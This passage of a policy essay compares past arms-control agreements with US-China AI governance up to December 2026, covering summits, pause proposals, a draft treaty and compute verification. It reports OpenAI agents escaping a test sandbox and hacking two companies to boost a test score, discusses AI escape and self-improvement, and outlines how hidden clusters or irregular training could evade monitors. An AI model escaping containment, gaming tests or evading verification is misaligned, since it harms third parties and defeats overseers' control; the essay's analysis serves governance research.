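The treaties between governments fit less well. The ban on Antarctic mining also forbids commercial prospecting, which could have shown members what they were giving up. American officials accepted the ban on orbital bombs because they thought such bombs were poor weapons, and they did not expect to learn otherwise. The Antarctic Treaty protected the right of both superpowers to claim territory later, but nobody thought waiting would reveal who owned the continent.

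The failures count more heavily against the explanation. The spread of nuclear weapons after 1946 and the introduction of multiple warheads in 1970 were among the hardest steps to undo, and the consequences of both were very uncertain. Henry Kissinger's later regrets about multiple warheads suggest that waiting would have been valuable. But a government cannot get that benefit by waiting alone if its rival may go ahead.

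Uncertainty about a weapon can be a reason to race as well as to wait, because arming also keeps a government's options open. Vaynman and Volpe describe a common argument that investing in an uncertain weapon is a sensible hedge against a rival's breakthrough. Soviet engineers presumably hedged this way during the test moratorium, and American generals did so by insisting on underground tests.

In the mining talks, neutral rules were easier to accept because the parties were uncertain where the oil was. Learning more would have made agreement harder, which is the opposite of what the option-value explanation requires.

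Negotiators' public statements are weak evidence of their motives. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty praised scientific cooperation, and Australia defended the mining ban as protection for nature, but governments were also thinking about territory and minerals. In 1958, Donald Quarles argued for postponing the treaty.

Rivals did not need to share a motive. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three aims: to reduce arsenals, to make war less likely by keeping the balance stable, and to gain an advantage. He shows that the Nixon administration pursued a mix of these in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If one government could have several reasons for signing a treaty, two governments could easily have had different ones. There is little evidence that option value persuaded the governments that signed these agreements, though it is a good argument for many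 of them.

### Missing cases and unwanted weapons

Fourteen cases are too few to test seven explanations properly, because seven conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 128 ways. The cases are not independent either, since three come from the same negotiations over nuclear tests. Larger collections help somewhat. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and *Dual Use Deception*, which covers 24 technologies, also points to the importance of telling compliance from cheating. But these collections cover weapons and armies, so they are weak evidence about biologists or fertility clinics.

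The choice of cases may also make restraint look rarer than it was, because people forget weapons that nobody built, as Matthijs Maas argued for Verfassungsblog. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. People often assume that such weapons could never have worked. Some restraint also happened without agreement. According to Scharre and Lamberth, both superpowers cancelled anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s after their talks had failed.

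A list of known negotiations can also make agreement look easier than it was, because it omits cases where two governments wanted a weapon so badly that neither suggested a ban. Violations can stay hidden too. In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention might well have scored "held", because the evidence of a breach was still in dispute. Some agreements now counted as successes may turn out to have been violated as more archives open.

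Sceptics argue more broadly that arms control works only where nobody needs it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that draws on the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards*, dismisses the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. The lenient American response to Soviet orbital missile tests in 1967 supports the point about violations, and the table's low-value column supports the broader argument.

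Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power and many kinds of medical research. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone gave up substantial value to avoid harming others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

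These examples show that societies do not take every profitable step, but they are weaker evidence about how rival states behave. A national regulator can punish a company that breaks its rules, but no one has similar power over the United States or Russia. Human cloning and heritable genome editing are more relevant, because countries with very different governments restricted both without a worldwide treaty. But no government believed that a rival would gain a decisive advantage by going first in either one.

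The sceptics are right that most of the bans covered things nobody particularly wanted to do, but some did not. The great powers limited their battleships for 14 years and the superpowers destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, although they valued these weapons. Governments may also take a step they don't particularly want to take because they fear what a rival might do. In 1957 the United States planned to claim part of Antarctica largely for fear of what the Soviet Union might do there, and a promise from both sides removed that reason. A step can also become more valuable after it is banned, as putting nuclear weapons in orbit has now that armies depend on satellites.

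## What rival states and companies have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments and companies want advanced AI far more than anyone wanted to mine Antarctica. By early December 2026, the United States and China had not publicly agreed to postpone or forbid any step in developing it. They had set up a dialogue, promised to open a channel for reporting incidents, and endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scientists and campaigners had asked for much more, and a few companies had adopted their own limits.

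| Kind of text | Main examples | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Call** | The pause letter of 2023, the red lines and superintelligence statements of 2025 | Nobody |
| **Talks** | Geneva in 2024, the US-China dialogue in 2026 | Nobody, unless they lead to an agreement |
| **Political or company commitment** | The Seoul company pledges and the Lima nuclear statement of 2024 | Those who made it, though no court can enforce it |
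| **Binding rule** | The European Union's AI Act of 2024 | Companies that offer AI in the EU |

### The pause letter and the first summits

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

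No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, another signatory, announced his own AI company in July 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, whereas the biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 included leaders of the field who wanted to do the experiments themselves. The limit was also vague because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, so its competitors could not have known exactly where to stop.

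In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not include a call to stop any work. In November the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They acknowledged that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks, but set no limits on what anyone could build.

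Sixteen companies went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They included the main American developers and one Chinese firm, Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is a conditional moratorium, which is more than the American and Chinese governments have accepted. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models exceed it.

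The EU's AI Act took effect that August. Companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must assess and reduce its most serious risks and report serious incidents. American and Chinese companies must comply if they offer such models in the EU. The act does not forbid companies to train larger models.

### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the exchanges as constructive, but they produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two governments planned a second round, but it never took place after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

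The one result came when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a longer document on military AI, drawn up at a conference in Seoul, that contained a similar principle. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. If that is right, the talks were less of a failure than they seemed at the time.

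The statement was easy to accept because American policy had required a human in the loop since 2022, and neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. The statement leaves out software that analyses warnings of an attack, though such software could influence a president's choice just as strongly. Nobody proposed to check compliance, and a real check would mean each country letting its rival examine its nuclear command system. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He would like the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

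### Red lines and the call to prohibit superintelligence

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement setting out red lines for AI. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their other red lines covered systems that seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers.

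A larger group took the idea to the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of the leading AI companies. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross, with robust enforcement. It gave examples but left governments to choose the limits. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

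A month later the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which asked for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition was to stay until two conditions were met:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The signatories were unusually varied and included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry; the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people have signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies have not.

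The proposed prohibition is really a moratorium, since it would end once its two conditions were met. Like the 2010 decision on geoengineering, it assigns nobody to judge whether its conditions are met, in this case whether scientists agree and whether public support is strong enough. The first condition is also demanding, because scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they could.

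### Beijing, May 2026

Official contact on AI resumed when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. According to Fudan University, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would produce a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This was an easy first step because both governments could agree to it without limiting themselves.

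Bessent also said that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, and that it would spread American practices and values to the rest of the world. Chinese experts wanted more equal terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules Washington wrote alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects, including how to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

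Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took four months.

### Washington, September 2026

The September summit followed several weeks of public alarm. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

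Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed an AI slowdown at first. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media saw them as fearmongering meant to help the United States.

The United States and China held their first official exchange on AI since 2024 in New York shortly before the summit, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described it as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it while also negotiating tariffs.

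Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's computers, the published texts would not settle whether Washington should report it, how soon, or whether Beijing could ask questions.

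The White House also tried to limit expectations. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen, and whether the November dialogue took place

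Both governments had promised another exchange for November. On the 10th, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the talks were still due, and nobody had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

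Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. There appears to be no public record of a separate dialogue session that month, so it is unclear whether one took place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. There is also no public evidence that the governments compared testing methods or opened the channel.

The only reported result is an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described on American television the next day. The table compares what each government made public in September and November.

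| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **September: name of the technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence |
| **September: next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **September: channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **November: human control** | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control |
| **November: source** | Bessent's television interview | Official summary of Xi's remarks |

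The September texts are nearly identical, apart from the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superhuman systems that the 2025 statement called for prohibiting. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's text did not use it. The difference between "by" and "in" November gave Washington slightly more freedom over the date, though both versions meant that the exchange should happen by the end of the month.

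The November accounts differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi supporting closer coordination on AI's risks and keeping AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Such summaries are selective, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, but it leaves the public with only one side's account of the understanding.

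Bessent's wording also varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that chooses a single target by itself, while the last might allow it if a person had ordered the wider operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" promised in Lima, because an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved but can hardly examine each one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

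The understanding did not slow their competition. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its makers intend. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it has better filters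 against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Anthropic's six-week pause is voluntary, involves only one company, and allows smaller-scale research to continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. One would expect a small effect if Anthropic's researchers keep working and its competitors keep training. The pause may still be useful for security or as an example to others, but the estimate does not measure those benefits.

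Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This system would be more like the Asilomar rules, which allowed riskier experiments under better containment, than a halt with a fixed date.

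Such limits need a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that actually came, *p*₂ to the second, and so on:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 (in practice, models predict fragments of words). Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that laboratories agreed not to go below.

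Perplexity is easy to measure, and it falls fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. A laboratory could therefore estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the limit. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

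The last objection may be the most serious. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks such as fixing software, can make the model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory close to the limit would therefore have a reason to use its computing power for reinforcement learning. Developers usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would also have a reason to game the test with a model that predicted the test passages badly and was just as useful for everything else.

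Older evidence supports Kaplan's first objection. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which could do very little useful work. A model can therefore be superhuman by this measure and far below human ability by most others. Kaplan did not reject a shared measure, however. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

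### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published one of the most detailed drafts of a binding agreement on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted the development of more capable AI until it could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

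The main limits concern the amount of computation used in training:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, the draft forbids training. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the limit is roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI used for a model it released in 2023.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations**, developers could train a model if they declared the work and let inspectors monitor it.
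- **Below 10²² operations**, they could train freely.

The draft sets a lower ceiling for further training of existing models. It also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check, such as finding ways to train equally capable models with much less computation.

Verification would begin with the chips. Governments would register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI chip introduced in 2022, and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies but hardly any individuals. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check what their owners did with them. States could also use their own satellites and intelligence services, and the draft protects whistleblowers.

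By a rough calculation, the owner of a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, just small enough to escape registration, could secretly train a model that should have been declared, but could not quickly train one above the ceiling. The chips can together perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that lower rate, they would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

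The ban on research would be much harder to verify, because satellites and customs officers cannot detect a new idea. The rest of the draft also depends on this ban. If someone found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the hidden cluster could do in six months what had previously taken five years. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken the agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

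## Which conditions for agreement hold for AI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt almost all work on more capable AI. Governments could instead forbid one dangerous step at a time, as they did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but still allowed them underground. Some steps in AI development look much more similar than others to those that rivals have given up.

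### Four steps that may be impossible to undo

The clearest example is publishing a dangerous model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so nobody can collect the copies once people have downloaded them. The biologists of 1974 had a similar fear that altered bacteria would spread and couldn't be recovered. But such bacteria tend to do badly outside the lab, while a copied file works as well as the original and people would keep it on purpose.

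Encryption software may be a closer precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and failed, partly because programmers shared the code openly. Vermeer warns policymakers against relying heavily on controlling software or model weights.

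A government that gives AI authority over the use of nuclear weapons can reverse the decision by switching the software off, much as it could bring down a bomb in orbit, but it cannot recall a missile after launch. The ban on orbital bombs is the closest precedent, because neither superpower badly wanted what it gave up and neither could fully check the other. But other countries can see a rocket launch, not a software change in a command bunker. Johnson's officials could also tolerate one hidden bomb, whereas one hidden program with authority over an arsenal could start a war.

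Developers can delete a model that might escape human control, as long as it stays on the computers where they put it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A more capable system that copied itself onto outside computers might be as hard to recall as published weights. The biologists behind the recombinant DNA pause also feared their own experiments, but they could breed bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and still learn what they wanted from them. AI companies, by contrast, earn their money from models that cope well with the outside world.

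The last step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human input. A company could in principle put people back in charge, but after a few generations its staff might not understand the system well enough to do so, and rivals that had carried on would be ahead. The closest case is missiles with multiple warheads, which became much harder to ban after the first test flights. Rivals could watch those flights, but AI development changes gradually and has no single test to watch for. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from less than 10 per cent before early 2025.

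### Value, actors and the lead

Every failed agreement concerned something that at least one side thought valuable, and both sides think advanced AI is worth a great deal. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring of 2026. On 1 May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy towards China, calls the newest models the most powerful hacking weapons anyone has made. Another Council article mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (National University of Singapore, 2026) reports that in July Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race, is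 probably going to win, period".

The US and Chinese governments do not value every step equally, though. Neither gains much from letting software launch a missile, and both have become less keen on open access to the most dangerous models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two newest models. A month later the more capable one, Mythos 5, was still restricted to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Tech Policy Press reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, partly because its leaders fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. If both governments already want to keep the weights of such models private, they would give up little by jointly promising to do so.

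The promise would have to exempt ordinary open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares them to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Chinese companies publish nearly all their models, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to stop publishing them as an attempt to hold back its industry.

Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the most capable models, and even fewer make the chips and equipment they depend on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, that three companies make the special memory those chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Fudan researchers are more pessimistic because they also count thousands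 of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source projects. These groups matter more each year, as the computing power needed for a given ability falls. The number of actors is therefore small enough for an agreement now, but it may not stay small.

The United States has a small lead over China in AI models and a large one in chips, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, which cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Euronews (2026) describes Chinese models as almost on par with Western ones. This near-parity in models is a better starting point for agreement than 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. But agreement depends on what each government thinks it would lose, and Semafor reports that in May the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called his country "the undisputed leader in the world". The United States would also give up more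 than China at first under a limit on computing power, because it has more chips to leave idle.

### Where to draw the line

Most proposals for a treaty set a ceiling on the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. A numerical ceiling is clear, but there is no agreement on what the number should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that name a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing power, so a ceiling that is safe today may be too high in two years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proving a developer stayed below a ceiling would not prove that the ceiling prevents the harm.

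Self-improvement is even harder to define. If AI already writes most of a company's code, any cutoff for when it starts to "run" the research is somewhat arbitrary. Governments could require a person to approve every new training run, but a manager who approves whatever the system suggests would satisfy the rule.

### What inspectors could see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and give off enough heat to require large cooling towers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A thousand chips need only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use, and a hundred fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single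 study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

An owner could make a site harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the ceilings in the treaty proposals. The times are based on the same assumption as the earlier calculation for sixteen chips, that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

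| Hidden H100 chips | Ceiling of 10²⁴ | Ceiling of 10²⁵ | Ceiling of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A strict ceiling on training computation is much easier to break in secret than a looser one, but a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would let developers use about 50 times as much computation as outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

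*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that governments should track AI chips rather than search for the buildings that house them. This would work best for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

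Informants might reveal some violations that inspectors miss. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements for lessons about AI and concluded that strong verification is essential. In one of its examples, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed the breach afterwards.

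Inspectors would have to check what the chips at a known site are doing, because an agreement might let a company run existing models for customers but not train new ones. In most large training runs, all the chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Customer requests arrive less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that picks out this rhythm even when the owner has hidden the training among declared work for customers. Over a long training run, the method caught most cheats within a day. It depends on the chips working in step, so a cheat might try a less regular form of training, which would probably be slower.

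No instrument can detect a better algorithm or count the copies of a model's weights. A rule against publishing weights would be easier to check than a rule against sharing them secretly, because outsiders can see when weights are published.

### How far verification research has got

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could probably get around these. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying, which need little new technology but work badly if everyone involved is loyal or lies well.

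Several groups are now testing equipment that could verify compliance with a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which records the traffic in a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the work to check the results against what the owner declared. Lucid Computing has a government-funded team trying to defeat its methods, and publishes the failures and successes. Both companies would benefit from a treaty that required such equipment, so the published failures will be especially useful.

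Verification technology is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is based on measurements from an H200, while a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that ordinary inspections could start now, but cites experts who consider the most rigorous audits, designed to catch active deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI might help a cheat defeat the checks.

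Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than engineering. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because inspectors might learn commercial secrets. An AI inspector could learn commercial and military secrets in the same visit. Vaynman and Volpe found that arms control almost never succeeded when a technology's military and civilian uses looked alike and were both widespread, as is true of AI. Baker and colleagues want equipment that would let a rival check whether the owner had kept the rule while revealing almost nothing else, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory did in the 1980s.

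Each government would also have to trust the equipment. On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to develop verification methods that both countries could accept. They conclude that the options vary in maturity and need more testing.

The table applies these conditions to the four steps. The scores are rough judgements, like those for the historical cases.

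| Step | Value to governments | Who can take it | Clear line | Visible breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing dangerous weights | Falling | A few companies | Partly | Yes |
| AI authority over nuclear use | Low | Nine nuclear states | Mostly | No |
| Training a system that may escape | High | A few companies | No | Partly |
| Letting AI run its own development | Very high | A few companies | No | Hardly |

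An early agreement is therefore most likely to cover the most dangerous models and the use of AI in nuclear command. Treaty supporters worry most about AI escaping human control and improving itself, but these risks have more in common with the issues on which past rivals failed to agree.

### A treaty or a technical exchange

Supporters of a treaty reply that no earlier technology threatened to escape everyone's control, so rivals may behave differently this time. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese experts to show that Beijing might be willing to agree to a treaty. One of them, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI will pose a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. Such statements show that influential Chinese scientists share the concern, but they do not decide policy.

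Many people in the industry want at least the ability to stop. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, a more modest request than a slowdown itself (Fortune, 2026). In an October poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (josefely, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 2026), though the question did not mention a treaty with China.

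MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China should not negotiate limits for now. They want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither country's precautions would depend on what the other did. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which, as they see it, the two sides negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured. They would keep chip exports off the agenda, along with any pressure on China to restrict its open models, though experts could discuss how to make such models more secure. They would leave red lines until the two sides had built some trust.

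The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would also start with testing but would not let either side explain how to extract dangerous information from a model. He rejects any deal in which Washington sells China better chips in return for safety promises. He thinks talks have a better chance now than in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

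A technical exchange could begin without inspectors, and its test results might persuade a government that doubts the danger. That could matter more than a signed promise, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever its rival promises. But two governments can agree about the danger and still race because each fears the other. Parallel restraint covers only the steps that each would have given up anyway. Scientists met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss detecting nuclear tests, and a limited treaty followed five years later, which is an encouraging precedent.

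### Fear of a trap

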